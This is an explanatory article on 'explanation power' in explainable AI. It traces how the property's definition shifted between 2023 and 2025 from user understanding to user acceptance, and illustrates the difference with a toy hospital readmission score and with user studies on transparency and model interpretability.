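# Explanation power in explainable AI: whether explanations convey a model's reasons to the user

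## What is an AI explanation, and what should it give the person who decides?

Explainable artificial intelligence, or XAI, is research that tries to make the outputs of AI systems understandable to the people who use them. It usually does this with an explanation, which is a chart, a sentence, a rule or a set of examples that appears next to a prediction and shows what led to it. Explanation power is one property researchers use to judge these explanations. *Towards a Comprehensive Human-Centred Evaluation Framework for Explainable AI* (Donoso-Guzmán, Ooge and colleagues, 2023) defines it as whether the causes an explanation selects make the user understand the reasons the model considered. The later *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (Donoso-Guzmán, Kacafírková and colleagues, 2025) instead defines it as whether those causes can make the user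 accept the prediction.

### Software that advises a person

Much of this research concerns decision support systems, software that gives a prediction or recommendation to a person who then decides. Of the 82 healthcare studies in the 2025 review, 50 dealt with decision support. *An overview of clinical decision support systems* (Sutton, Pincock and colleagues, 2020) traces the medical versions back to the 1970s. In the traditional design, people write IF-THEN rules, the software matches a patient's details against them, and a clinician sees the result and decides. Newer systems instead use machine learning to find patterns in data. Clinicians often cannot see the logic behind what these systems recommend, which is why people call them black boxes.

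US law exempts some clinical decision support software from regulation as a medical device. One condition is that the software must be intended to let health professionals independently review the basis of a recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on the software. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), non-binding guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration, recommends that developers name the inputs, describe in plain language the method and the data behind it, and show relevant facts about the particular patient, including any missing values. The FDA is concerned about automation bias, people's tendency to over-rely on a suggestion from an automated system, which can lead a clinician to follow bad advice or fail to act because no prompt appeared. Urgency makes the bias worse, and the FDA does not think software for time-critical decisions can meet the condition,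 since the clinician is unlikely to have time to review the basis of the recommendation.

This is a legal test for one profession in one country, but it offers a workable general standard: the person who decides should get enough of the basis for a recommendation to check it against their own judgment.

### A model, its prediction and its explanation

Take a hospital that wants to know which patients are likely to need readmission, a return to hospital soon after discharge. Its software computes a score for each patient:

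score = 3 × (earlier admission) + 2 × (kidney disease) + 1 × (lives alone)

Each item counts as 1 if it is true of the patient and 0 otherwise. A patient who scores at least 4 gets the flag "high risk of readmission". One patient has all three traits and so scores 6. A nurse sees the flag and has to decide whether to arrange extra care at home.

The model here is the formula with its threshold of 4, and the prediction is the flag. An explanation method is a separate procedure that takes the model and this patient's data and produces an account of why the flag came up. "The model's reasons" means the inputs that produced the output and how they combined, without implying that the model thinks.

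A model this small hardly needs the method. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, observe that the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself. A large neural network is too complicated for that, so researchers build a simpler model that approximates it and show users that instead. An explanation is called post-hoc when a separate method produces it after the model has made its prediction. Of the 82 studies in the healthcare review, 51 used post-hoc methods. An approximation can be wrong, and although anyone can check an explanation of the readmission formula by hand, the nurse would have no easy way to check one of a real black box.

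Even a simple formula may explain a decision to one reader and not to another. A statistician can understand the weights 3, 2 and 1 at a glance, but a nurse who has never seen a weighted score may not. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues, 2019) therefore includes the audience in its definition, calling an AI system explainable if it produces details or reasons that make its functioning clear or easy to understand for a given audience.

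### Four kinds of explanation

The table shows four common kinds of explanation and what each would give the nurse about the flagged patient.

| Kind | What it offers | For the flagged patient |
|---|---|---|
| Feature importance | A number for each input's share in the result | Earlier admission +1.5, kidney disease +1.0, lives alone +0.5 |
| Counterfactual | A change in the inputs that would change the result | Without the earlier admission the score would be 3 and there would be no flag |
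| Example-based | Similar cases | Another patient with the same three traits, who also got the flag |
| Rule-based | A condition from which the result follows | IF earlier admission AND kidney disease, THEN high risk |

Most studies of AI explanations use feature importance. Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues found it in 58 of the 82 studies they reviewed, compared with 14 for example-based explanations, 10 for rules and 8 for counterfactuals. What they call data-centric explanations, which describe the data to give the user context, appeared in 20. The boundaries between these categories are not fixed. *EUCA* (Jin, Fan and colleagues, 2021), a design framework for explanations aimed at people without technical training, classifies counterfactuals as examples.

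SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced, was the most common single method in the healthcare review, with 17 studies. It borrows from game theory. *Generating Counterfactual and Contrastive Explanations using SHAP* (2019) describes each feature (an input, such as kidney disease) as a player in a game and the prediction as the payout, which SHAP divides fairly among the players. More exactly, SHAP divides the difference between the prediction being explained and the average prediction.

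Suppose half of the hospital's patients have each trait, independently of the others. The average score is then 3, and SHAP divides the difference between 3 and 6 among the features. For a weighted sum, a feature's share is its weight times the difference between the patient's value and the average value. Earlier admission gets 3 × (1 − 0.5) = 1.5, kidney disease gets 1.0 and living alone gets 0.5, which add up to the full difference of 3. In more complicated models, a feature's share depends on which other features the method has already taken into account, so SHAP averages the share over every possible order of the features.

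The shares depend on the comparison group as well as on the model. If 90 per cent of the hospital's patients had an earlier admission, that trait's share would fall to 3 × (1 − 0.9) = 0.3, and kidney disease would have the largest share, 1.0, even though the formula was the same. A nurse could then wrongly assume that the trait with the longest bar on the chart has the largest weight in the model.

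Every explanation in the table is true of the model but incomplete. The counterfactual omits kidney disease and living alone, although removing both would also cancel the flag. The rule omits living alone, although an earlier admission plus either kidney disease or living alone reaches 4. These two traits are therefore interchangeable for the flag, yet SHAP gives one twice the credit of the other. The two explanations are consistent because SHAP accounts for the score and the rule accounts for the flag, but a nurse who sees only one could easily think it is complete. The similar patient is vaguer still, since the nurse has to guess which of the shared traits mattered.

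Counterfactuals have more practical appeal than the toy case shows. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) discusses them as a way for people to understand automated decisions, contest them and alter future ones. The counterfactual in the toy case can at most help the nurse understand or contest the decision, because nobody can undo an earlier admission.

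### From the model to the user

The table lists finished explanations. In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of how philosophers, psychologists and cognitive scientists understand explanation, Miller (2017) argues that the finished product is one of three parts. The first is a cognitive process, in which an explainer works out the causes of an event and selects some of them. The second is the explanation which that process produces. The third is a social process, in which the explainer passes knowledge to someone else, usually to give them enough information to understand the causes.

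The survey found that people rarely expect a complete list of causes. They pick out one or two, and biases affect the choice. It also found that people ask contrastive questions, wanting to know why one thing happened instead of another. Suppose the nurse asks why the first patient was flagged and the patient in the next bed was not. If the neighbour has kidney disease and lives alone but has no earlier admission, and so scores 3, the answer is the first patient's earlier admission. If the neighbour instead has only an earlier admission, which also scores 3, the answer is kidney disease or living alone, even though the first patient's score is the same.

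In their 2023 framework, Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues turned Miller's account into four elements. They renamed the cognitive process "generation" and the social process "communication". They split the product into "abstraction" (the selected causes, before anyone decides how to display them) and "format" (how the user sees them). The split was practical because some measurements work only for one format. For example, a score for machine-translated text can't be used on a bar chart.

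The model's reasons can go missing at any of the four.

When generating an explanation, the method may pick the wrong causes. Suppose it approximates the hospital's formula using old records in which almost everyone with kidney disease also had an earlier admission. The approximation might attribute to kidney disease an effect that the earlier admission had on the formula's result. The user would then get a false reason, even if the later steps presented it clearly.

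At abstraction, the causes may be right while the content is too thin. The three SHAP numbers include no threshold, so the nurse cannot tell from them whether the patient barely qualified for the flag or would have kept it without the kidney disease. (The patient would have kept it, with a score of exactly 4.)

The format of an explanation can undermine adequate content. For example, a designer who wants a tidy chart might show only bars above 0.6, which would hide the bar for living alone.

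A correct, complete and legible explanation can still fail to communicate. The nurse may be busy and read only the first line. Or the nurse may read "lives alone +0.5" as a medical finding that company at home would lower this patient's risk, when the number is only part of how the formula calculated its score. Someone would have to ask the nurse to discover that mistake, because inspecting the chart would not reveal it.

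### Studies with users and metrics without them

A user study shows people an explanation and records what they do, answer or report. A computed metric is a formula that a program applies to the explanation or to the method that produced it, without involving users. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, sort evaluations into three levels by whether they involve real people and real tasks.

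Their application-grounded level tests explanations with real people doing the real task. Their example is doctors diagnosing patients. For the readmission model, it would be ward nurses planning actual discharges with and without the explanation. This is the most direct test, but it is slow and expensive.

The human-grounded level uses real people but simplifies the task so that lay volunteers can take part. In forward simulation, one such test, participants see an explanation and a case and must predict the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. For example, a volunteer might have to predict the output for a patient with kidney disease who lives alone. The right answer is "no flag", since the score is 3. Someone who has seen only the three SHAP numbers doesn't know the threshold and must guess.

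Evaluation at the functionally-grounded level involves no people. A program computes a proxy for quality, such as how few causes the explanation contains. By that measure the one-cause counterfactual beats the SHAP list, regardless of what a nurse would think of either. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider such proxies most appropriate once experiments with people have validated the class of models in question. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), who surveyed 97 papers with user studies in *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI*, likewise warn that automated measures are not guaranteed to reflect what people prefer.

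Experiments with people are nonetheless rare. In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Smith and colleagues (2025) searched 18,254 papers on explainability and interpretability and found that 128, or 0.7 per cent, included some form of human study. Rong and colleagues cite a figure of about 20 per cent, but they count only projects that evaluate explanations, while Suh and colleagues count the whole literature. Keyword searches also miss studies that use unexpected words, so the lower figure may be somewhat too low. The studies that do involve users are often small. In the 2025 healthcare review, 21 of the 41 purely quantitative studies had 16 participants or fewer.

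User studies also differ in what they measure. Rong and colleagues sort the outcomes into trust, understanding, usability and the joint performance of person and AI, and a good result on one does not guarantee a good result on the others. The nurse may like the chart, trust the software and arrange the extra care without being able to explain why this patient scored 6. A study that measured only her trust would not show whether the chart had conveyed the model's reasons, which is the main question when the user is supposed to check the recommendation before acting on it.

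## How is explanation power defined, and why did the definition change?

By 2022, researchers had too many terms for describing whether a chart conveyed the model's reasons. They often used different names for the same property, usually because they measured it in different ways. One survey, for example, used "representativeness" for evaluations without users and "general and probable" for studies with them, although both terms refer to how many cases the same causes can explain. In their 2023 framework, Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues tried to reduce these terms to a single list, which included explanation power.

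### From 29 papers to one list

They searched Google Scholar in late October 2022 for work on the properties, metrics and evaluation of explainable AI. The search went back to 2017, the year Doshi-Velez and Kim published their three levels of evaluation, and returned about 5,970 results. The team read titles through page 25, the first page with no relevant results, and kept 80 works. They cut these to 19 by reading the abstracts, and the full papers when in doubt. Papers from the reference lists of those 19, plus a review of explanations in recommender systems, brought the total to 29.

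The team coded these papers using grounded theory, in which researchers build their categories from the texts instead of starting with a fixed list. They marked every passage that defined a property, described a way to measure one or connected two of them. They then gave each definition the label that fitted it best, regardless of the term used in the original paper, and wrote one definition for each label. For instance, they combined "plausibility", "coherence with prior beliefs" and "novelty" into a single scale called information expectedness, which measures how much an explanation's content surprises the user. They also wrote their own definition of explanation power to cover several earlier ones.

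### Why it counts as a perception

Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues organised the list using a framework that Knijnenburg and Willemsen had developed for recommender systems, the software that suggests films or products. They added a seventh component, explanation aspects, to the framework's six because a recommender selects an object that already exists, whereas an explanation method produces a new one whose quality someone has to judge.

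| Component | What it covers | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Objective system aspects | Facts about the model and the explanation method | Model performance, consistency between runs |
| Explanation aspects | Qualities of the explanation itself | Necessity, sufficiency, correctness, size |
| Subjective system aspects | How users perceive the system | Explanation power, cognitive load |
| User experience | What using the system is like | Understanding, trust, satisfaction |
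| Interaction | What users do with the system | Speed, task performance, reliance |
| Personal characteristics | The user | Experience in the field (added in 2025) |
| Situational characteristics | The circumstances of use | Difficulty of the case (added in 2025) |

The framework is based on the idea that a change to a system affects what people do partly by changing what they perceive. Researchers who measure the steps in between can therefore tell whether a change worked and why.

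Explanation power belongs with users' perceptions because it depends on the reader. In the readmission example, a program can check from the formula whether the earlier admission is necessary for the flag. But the chart may convey this fact to a statistician and not to a nurse, so its explanation power can differ between them. The 2023 framework allows computed measures of some perceptions, including explanation power, but only as proxies for the real value.

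### The 2023 definition and its sources

The 2023 definition is quite demanding because it requires the selected causes to make the user understand the reasons the model considered. For example, a nurse who learns only a medical fact from the chart does not yet know why the software flagged the patient.

The same paper also describes explanation power more loosely, as the perceived quality of the selected causes and as something that provides valuable justifications for the model's behaviour. Neither description is equivalent to the definition. A nurse can think highly of the causes on a chart while misunderstanding how the formula used them, and a justification can be valuable to her without being the model's reason. The 2023 paper therefore left some room for the change that came two years later.

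Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues cite four sources for the property. One of them, *Connecting Algorithmic Research and Usage Contexts* (Liao, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), lists twelve criteria for a good explanation, but none is called explanation power. The nearest are faithfulness, meaning that the explanation is true to how the AI arrives at its recommendations, and comprehensibility, meaning that it is easy to understand. The 2023 definition effectively requires an explanation to meet both criteria.

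A 2019 survey of research on interpretable machine learning, also among the sources, is closer to the 2023 wording. According to the survey, an explanation should make its audience understand the reasoning behind a prediction, and this matters more than giving the most correct answer. Of the remaining sources, *Notions of explainability and evaluation approaches for explainable artificial intelligence* (Vilone and Longo, 2021) is a systematic review that covers attempts to define explainability. Wanner and colleagues (2022) studied how good people perceive explanations to be, which fits the looser description of explanation power as perceived quality.

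Explanation power in explainable AI concerns the effect of an explanation on a user. It differs from "explanatory power" in the philosophy of science, which is how well a theory accounts for the facts, for instance by covering more of them or by making surprising ones expected.

### The predicted chain from causes to understanding

The 2023 framework also predicts that three qualities of the explanation influence explanation power, which in turn increases understanding.

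One of the three is necessity, which means that the prediction changes when the cause changes. For the patient with a score of 6, the earlier admission is necessary, but kidney disease is not, because the model would still flag the patient without kidney disease.

Another is sufficiency. A set of causes is sufficient if the prediction holds whatever values the other causes take. An earlier admission and kidney disease together are sufficient, since they score 5 whether or not the patient lives alone. The earlier admission alone scores only 3, so an explanation that names nothing else gives the nurse a necessary cause but not a sufficient set.

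The last is contrastivity, which is high when the explanation contains reasons that distinguish this outcome from other possible ones. If the software printed "this patient was recently in our care" beside every patient, flagged or not, the sentence could be true, but the nurse couldn't learn from it why this patient was flagged.

The paper offers little evidence that such qualities help a user understand, though they plausibly do. Only the link from necessity to explanation power has a citation, to Liao and colleagues, who surveyed people about which criteria matter to them. An opinion survey cannot establish that showing people necessary causes improves their understanding. Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues acknowledge that they inferred the other links from the definitions. They present the whole network as hypotheses for future user studies to test with structural equation modelling, a statistical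 technique that estimates many relations between variables at once.

The prediction that more explanation power goes with more understanding has a further problem. If explanation power means that the causes make the user understand the model's reasons, the prediction follows almost directly from the definition. It is informative only if explanation power means the perceived quality of the causes. It could then be false, because people might rate an explanation highly and learn nothing from it.

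The paper's worked example suggests that explanation power did not yet have much of a role. In the example, medical staff see a prediction of whether a patient will return to the emergency department within 30 days, together with a SHAP chart, and decide whether to discharge the patient. The properties the paper lists as worth measuring in this situation include understanding, trust, cognitive load and the size of the explanation, but not explanation power.

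### The 2025 redefinition

The 2023 list came from papers about how to evaluate explanations. For the 2025 review, Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues used healthcare studies that had evaluated explanations. On 15 May 2024, they collected 13,860 records from five databases. After they removed duplicates and screened titles and abstracts, 1,346 papers remained to be read in full. Of these, 274 concerned healthcare, and 82 met all the criteria.

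To be included, a study had to use a real AI model, generate its explanations with a reproducible computational method, and recruit participants who knew something relevant to the task. The first requirement excluded "Wizard of Oz" experiments, in which a person secretly plays the part of the AI. The team then compared each study's measures with the 2023 definitions, again ignoring what the study called those measures.

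After this comparison, the team changed the definition of explanation power so that the selected causes have to achieve acceptance of the prediction instead of understanding. They had come to think that the old definition was more about understanding the explanation than about whether the reasons could make a user accept the prediction. They had also noticed that many papers discussed how convincing the reasons were and how much users changed their decisions after reading them.

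The same revision divided understanding into understanding the explanation, which means reading correctly what it says, and understanding model behaviour, which means grasping how the model arrives at its outputs. The framework therefore still includes the old meaning of explanation power, under other names.

Fifteen of the 82 studies measured explanation power in the new sense. Six looked at how much users' own predictions changed after they saw the explanation, and four looked at how often users agreed with the system or how their perception of the model changed. The other five relied on what participants reported.

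The new definition of explanation power covers several measures of influence, some of which belonged to other properties in 2023, when the term meant something else. The 2023 framework listed comparing users' actions before and after an explanation as a measure of helpfulness, and willingness to accept an AI agent's advice as a measure of reliance. The 2025 review defines reliance as willingness to hand control of the task to the machine. Where studies had used "reliance" for changes in users' decisions, the team counted those changes as explanation power instead.

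It also makes the 2023 predictions hard to check. The review reports links between explanation power and five other properties: certainty, confidence, usefulness, information expectedness and structure. It reports no links to necessity, sufficiency, contrastivity or understanding. This does not support the original chain, but it does not refute it either, because the studies were measuring a different property by then.

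### Accepting, agreeing and changing one's mind

The review does not use the new definition consistently, which makes it harder to apply. Its table of properties defines explanation power as the capability to make the user accept the prediction. A later summary describes it as how much users change their minds because of the explanation. The measures the team filed under it include the rate at which users agree with the system and a question about whether a chart convinces the user "to accept or reject" the recommendation. These definitions and measures can diverge, as the readmission software shows.

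Suppose software flags a patient as needing extra care after a nurse has already decided the same thing. She reads the explanation and agrees with the prediction, but she hasn't changed her mind about anything. This would count as a success in a study that measures agreement, but not in one that measures whether explanations change users' minds.

Suppose another nurse believes the flag at first, then reads the explanation, finds a mistake in it and decides against extra care. The explanation has convinced her to reject the recommendation, so she could honestly give the highest answer to the question about accepting or rejecting. Yet by the definition in the table, the explanation has failed because she did not accept the prediction.

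One of the filed measures is closer to the old definition than the new one. It compares how important users think each input is before and after they see an explanation. A nurse might rank kidney disease lower because she has learned how the formula works, without accepting any flags.

The review describes explanation power as covering changes in a user's decision after seeing the prediction "and/or" the explanation, but the prediction alone can change a decision. If a nurse moves from "probably fine" to "high risk" after seeing the flag, the three bars beside it may have had no effect. To attribute a change to the selected causes, as the definition requires, a study needs a comparison with people who saw only the prediction.

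The most sensible reading of the 2025 definition is therefore that explanation power is the extra acceptance that the causes themselves produce. This excludes agreement that would have happened anyway and changes of mind in the opposite direction.

### Four cases

On this reading, the same explanation can satisfy one definition and fail the other. The table shows different explanations and nurse responses for the patient with a score of 6.

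| | She accepts the flag | She rejects the flag |
|---|---|---|
| The explanation conveys the reasons | She sees the weights and the threshold, confirms the three traits and arranges extra care | She sees the same display, notices that the earlier admission belongs to another patient and dismisses the flag |
| The explanation does not convey the reasons | She reads "high risk because of kidney disease", finds it plausible and arranges extra care | She sees three bars without labels, can make nothing of them and ignores the flag |

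When the nurse understands and accepts the flag, the explanation does well under both definitions. She can work out which traits the flag depends on, has checked them against what she knows of the patient, and agrees with the result.

The 2025 definition has difficulty with a nurse who understands the explanation but rejects the prediction. She sees the same display and understands it just as well, but she knows that the earlier admission in the record belongs to someone with the same surname. Without the 3 points for that admission, the score is 3 and there should be no flag, so she is right to dismiss it. Her rejection depends on the explanation, because a bare flag would have given her no reason to look at the admission record. The FDA guidance asks for this kind of independent review. Under the 2023 definition, the explanation did as well here as when she accepted the prediction, but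 under the 2025 definition it had no power because she did not accept the prediction.

The results are reversed for the kidney explanation. It has high power in the 2025 sense because it is short, fits what the nurse knows about medicine, and persuades her. But it gives her a false picture of the model. Kidney disease contributes only 2 points, so it was neither necessary nor sufficient for this flag. If a patient with kidney disease but neither of the other traits arrives next week, the nurse will wrongly expect the model to flag them.

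The unlabelled bars fail under both definitions. But the two failures are not quite the same, because a nurse who distrusts software on principle might have ignored the flag even if the bars had been well labelled.

*A New Perspective on Evaluation Methods for Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2023) sorts evaluation methods by whether they target the explanatory information, the user's understanding or the desiderata, which are the further goals an explanation is supposed to serve. In these terms, the 2023 definition of explanation power concerns understanding, while the 2025 definition concerns acceptance, a possible desideratum. The case of the mistaken record is a reason to doubt that people should always want an explanation to achieve acceptance.

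### The case for each definition

The 2023 definition fits the purpose of decision support, which involves a person because the software can be wrong. An explanation that helps her recognise a bad prediction serves that purpose, so it seems wrong for a measure to score it lower for doing so. Liao and colleagues name appropriate reliance as a common aim of people who make decisions with AI, which includes knowing when not to follow the AI. They also distinguish the properties of a good explanation from the outcomes of using it, such as better decisions. By that distinction, acceptance looks more like an outcome than a property.

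Their survey results are consistent with this. They asked 35 experts in explainable AI and 32 crowd workers with financial assets to rate the twelve criteria from 1 to 5. For decision support, the three highest average ratings went to conveying the AI's uncertainty (4.31), disclosing the explanation's limitations (4.24) and faithfulness (4.22). Each of these can give a user reason to reject a prediction. The evidence is modest because the samples were small and the criteria did not include persuasiveness.

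Defenders of the 2025 definition can reply that the old one was redundant. Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues want a framework whose properties do not overlap, and once it had two separate kinds of understanding, a third property about understanding the model's reasons added little. Researchers were already studying influence on decisions under various names, and it is easier to observe than understanding. The review found that studies mostly measured understanding by asking participants about it, and people tend to overestimate how well they understand things. Researchers can see whether a decision changes from one screen to the next without relying on such self-assessment. An explanation that never influences a decision also will not improve care, even if it is faithful to the model.

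This is a good argument for measuring acceptance, but a weaker one for treating more acceptance as better, which is not part of the 2025 definition. Suppose an explanation raises the share of flags that nurses accept from 60 to 90 per cent, equally for correct and mistaken flags. The explanation has considerable power in the 2025 sense, but the nurses are no better at telling which flags to believe. A researcher would have to measure acceptance separately for correct and mistaken flags to find this out.

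Only one of the 82 studies in the review measured correctness, meaning whether the causes shown in an explanation were the ones the model used. In nearly all the others, users who accepted a prediction may have done so for reasons that had little to do with the model.

The 2025 definition is therefore defensible as a measure of influence, as long as readers don't take a high value to mean that users understood. That mistake is easy to make because the name stayed the same when the meaning changed. Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues urge other researchers to reuse their property names exactly, even where this becomes repetitive, to make results easier to compare. A study that reports explanation power also has to state which definition it follows, because the name alone doesn't identify it.

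## How does explanation power differ from transparency and from understanding?

Transparency is about what someone could find out about a model, while explanation power in the 2023 sense is about what an explanation conveys to a particular user. People easily confuse the two because both involve seeing why a model produced its output. Researchers add to the confusion by using "transparency" for three different things.

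### Three meanings of transparency

Some researchers call a model transparent if it is simple enough to inspect. Silva, Schrum and colleagues (2022), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, give small decision trees, rule lists and simple linear models as examples of models people can read directly. They contrast these with models that come with a separate explanation, which may not match how the model decided. The readmission formula is transparent in this sense because a reader can follow it using simple addition.

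Transparency can also mean disclosure, or how much a developer reveals about a system. The FDA asks for this kind of transparency in its guidance on clinical software. A simple model may have none, for instance if a hospital's supplier treats the formula as a trade secret. A company could also fully disclose a neural network by publishing the millions of numbers inside it, but nobody would be able to make sense of them.

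Perceived transparency is how open a system seems to its users. Researchers usually measure it with a questionnaire. If the hospital put a colourful chart next to each flag, nurses might rate the software as more transparent even if the chart had nothing to do with the formula.

### A full printout and a short explanation

A decision tree is a flowchart of yes-or-no checks that ends in a prediction. Suppose the hospital replaces its formula with a tree in which every patient passes through ten checks. The complete tree has 1,023 checks and 1,024 endpoints. If the hospital gives the nurse a printout of the whole tree, the model is fully transparent in the sense of disclosure, and she can trace any patient's route by hand. But the printout has little explanation power because it doesn't show which of a patient's ten checks mattered, so the nurse has to work that out herself.

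That is difficult even with a tree small enough to fit on a card. The readmission formula flags a patient who has had an earlier admission and also has kidney disease or lives alone. One tree that gives the same predictions asks about kidney disease first and then about the earlier admission. It asks about living alone only if the patient has no kidney disease. The patient with all three traits takes this route:

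kidney disease: yes → earlier admission: yes → flag

A nurse who reads the route correctly could wrongly conclude that the flag depended on kidney disease. Without kidney disease, the patient would still have been flagged for living alone. A second tree could ask about living alone first and make the same prediction for every possible patient, but this patient's route would then include living alone and omit kidney disease. The nurse could see everything in either tree and still be wrong about what the flag depended on.

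The opposite case is a secret neural network with a good explanation. A message next to the flag reads, "Without the earlier admission, the model would not have flagged this patient." If that is true, the nurse has learned a decisive reason for the flag, even though she can't inspect the model and the supplier has disclosed nothing else.

However, her new knowledge is narrow. She cannot check the sentence against the model, and she does not know what the model would do with the next patient. Most explanations that researchers have tested in healthcare are similarly narrow. Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues found that 69 of their 82 studies used only local explanations, which account for a single prediction. The other 13 included a global explanation, which describes the model as a whole.

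### What people learned from a visible model

Researchers have often assumed that people understand models they can inspect. *Should We Trust (X)AI?* (Sperrle, El-Assady and colleagues, 2020) quotes an earlier survey that lists decision trees, rules and linear models as easy for humans to understand. It contrasts this with experiments in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018), which tested the assumption on 3,800 people.

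The participants, who were ordinary internet users in the United States, estimated the prices of apartments in one New York neighbourhood with the help of a linear model. The simplest version of the model used two features:

price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

Another version of the model used these and six other features, including the number of bedrooms and the distance to the subway. Some participants saw the model's numbers and others saw only its prediction. The researchers chose the apartments so that both versions gave the same rounded price in almost every case. Any difference between the groups therefore came from how the researchers presented the model.

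In the first experiment, 1,250 people practised on ten apartments and then went through twelve new ones. For each new apartment, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and gave their own estimate of the price. The version of the paper published in 2021 reports these averages for the ten ordinary apartments:

| What participants saw | Error when guessing the model's prediction | Distance between their own estimate and the model's |
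|---|---|---|
| Two features, numbers visible | $132,000 | $155,000 |
| Two features, numbers hidden | $206,000 | $144,000 |
| Eight features, numbers visible | $261,000 | $164,000 |
| Eight features, numbers hidden | $239,000 | $151,000 |

Seeing the two-feature model's numbers reduced people's average error in predicting its output by $74,000. But with eight features, people who saw the numbers did $22,000 worse than people who saw none. This result deserves some caution because the researchers had not planned to test whether the visible eight-feature model was the hardest to predict, although it recurred in a second experiment with 750 people and lower prices. It suggests that showing users more of a model can make it harder to understand.

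People who understood the model better did not follow it more closely. The researchers had expected the visible two-feature model to attract more agreement than the hidden eight-feature one, but found no significant difference. Participants would have benefited from following the model more closely, because their own estimates were less accurate on average. A third experiment, with 1,000 people, measured weight of advice, which is how far a person moves from their first estimate toward the advice, as a share of the distance between the two. It again found no significant difference between the groups using those two models.

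The two definitions of explanation power lead to different conclusions about these results. The visible two-feature model did well by the 2023 standard of understanding, but it produced no measurable increase in acceptance, and the 2025 definition requires such an increase. The comparison is imperfect because participants saw the whole formula instead of causes selected for one apartment, though with only two features there was little to select.

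In a pilot for the third experiment, people who had seen the two-feature model on earlier apartments began to give first estimates close to its predictions before seeing them. They had probably learned the price of a bathroom and were applying it themselves. Measuring only how much people change their estimates after seeing a prediction would miss this influence.

### When the visible model was wrong

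Transparency might still be useful if it helped people notice mistakes. To test this, the researchers invented an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet. The two-feature model adds $350,000 for each bathroom regardless of the layout, so it priced the apartment at $1,516,000. People who saw the model's numbers stayed closer to this inflated price than people who did not. For a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms, the groups did not differ significantly in how far they departed from the model, but those who saw its numbers made less accurate estimates.

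Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the numbers had distracted people from the odd layout. In a fourth experiment, they showed some of the 800 participants a message saying that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. As before, people who saw the model's numbers did worse at correcting its mistake when there was no message, but there was no significant difference when the message was shown. This fits information overload, but does not directly show what people were paying attention to. The disadvantage had also disappeared in the third experiment, in which people committed to an estimate before seeing the model.

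The researchers found the model's flaw by looking at the same numbers the participants saw. They noticed the large amount the model added per bathroom and designed apartments to exploit it. The model was equally transparent to both groups, but only the researchers knew what to look for and had time to look.

The experiments used one kind of model, one task and people without special training, so they do not show that transparency generally harms decisions. The researchers acknowledge that doctors or data scientists might respond differently. They also give reasons to want transparency that are unrelated to the accuracy of individual decisions, such as letting officials confirm that a model used in court does not rely on race.

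### Transparency as an impression

Questionnaires about transparency raise a different problem, because users can rate a system as open without having seen anything of how it works. Silva and colleagues asked 286 people to answer multiple-choice questions about short texts with help from a virtual agent. The agent suggested an answer and, depending on the group, gave one of seven kinds of explanation or none. Participants then filled in a questionnaire about how explainable the agent was.

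The researchers used factor analysis, a statistical method that groups questions people tend to answer in similar ways. They found three groups and interpreted them as transparency, usability and simulatability (how well users feel they could predict the agent). The questions within each group were reasonably consistent, scoring between 0.81 and 0.83 on a scale where 1 is perfect. So when people judge an explanation, they seem to distinguish between how open the system is and how easy it is to use.

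However, this study measured only participants' impressions of transparency. The researchers wrote the explanations themselves to make sure they were good, so a high rating could not mean that a participant had seen how a real model worked. Silva and colleagues also did the grouping after the fact, and they say the questionnaire still needs testing in other studies. Higher ratings were associated with more trust and better performance, but explanations did not change how often people complied with the agent's suggestions.

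Rehman (2026), in *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems*, went further and treated transparency entirely as perception. Rehman surveyed 342 AI users in South Korea, each of whom rated one system of their choice. The paper distinguishes algorithmic transparency, whether a system's processes are visible, from cognitive transparency, whether users experience its reasoning as understandable. Only algorithmic transparency had its own survey questions, and even those measured users' impressions. Rehman did not examine the systems or record which ones users chose.

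People who rated their system as more transparent also said they understood it better. A rise of one standard deviation in perceived transparency went with a rise of about 0.3 standard deviations in reported understanding (standardised coefficient 0.297), with the other ratings in the model held constant. The coefficient for perceived explainability was 0.349. Together with people's general knowledge of AI, these ratings accounted for 38 per cent of the variation in reported understanding. The link between explainability and understanding was more than three times as strong among people who knew a lot about AI (0.541) as among those who knew little (0.156).

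This is useful evidence about how people see AI systems, but it cannot establish that people understood the more transparent ones better. Someone may rate a chatbot highly on both just because they like it. Rehman warns that users may overestimate their understanding, and Sperrle and colleagues had earlier complained that studies rarely distinguish reported understanding from demonstrated understanding.

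### Painting the black box white

A study of doctors shows how far impressions can be from a model's workings. In *Painting the Black Box White*, Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues (2023) asked 25 residents and 19 specialists in cardiology to read 20 ECGs (recordings of the heart's electrical activity). For each ECG, the doctors saw a diagnosis and later a written explanation, both supposedly from an AI system. The system was simulated, with diagnoses that were right in 70 per cent of cases and explanations written by a cardiologist.

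A typical explanation supported a diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, by pointing to missing and irregular waves in the ECG. This medical justification gives a reason to believe the diagnosis, and a doctor can check it against the recording. But it contains no information about how a model reached the diagnosis, and in this case there was no model. None of the 20 explanations could therefore have had any explanation power by the 2023 definition.

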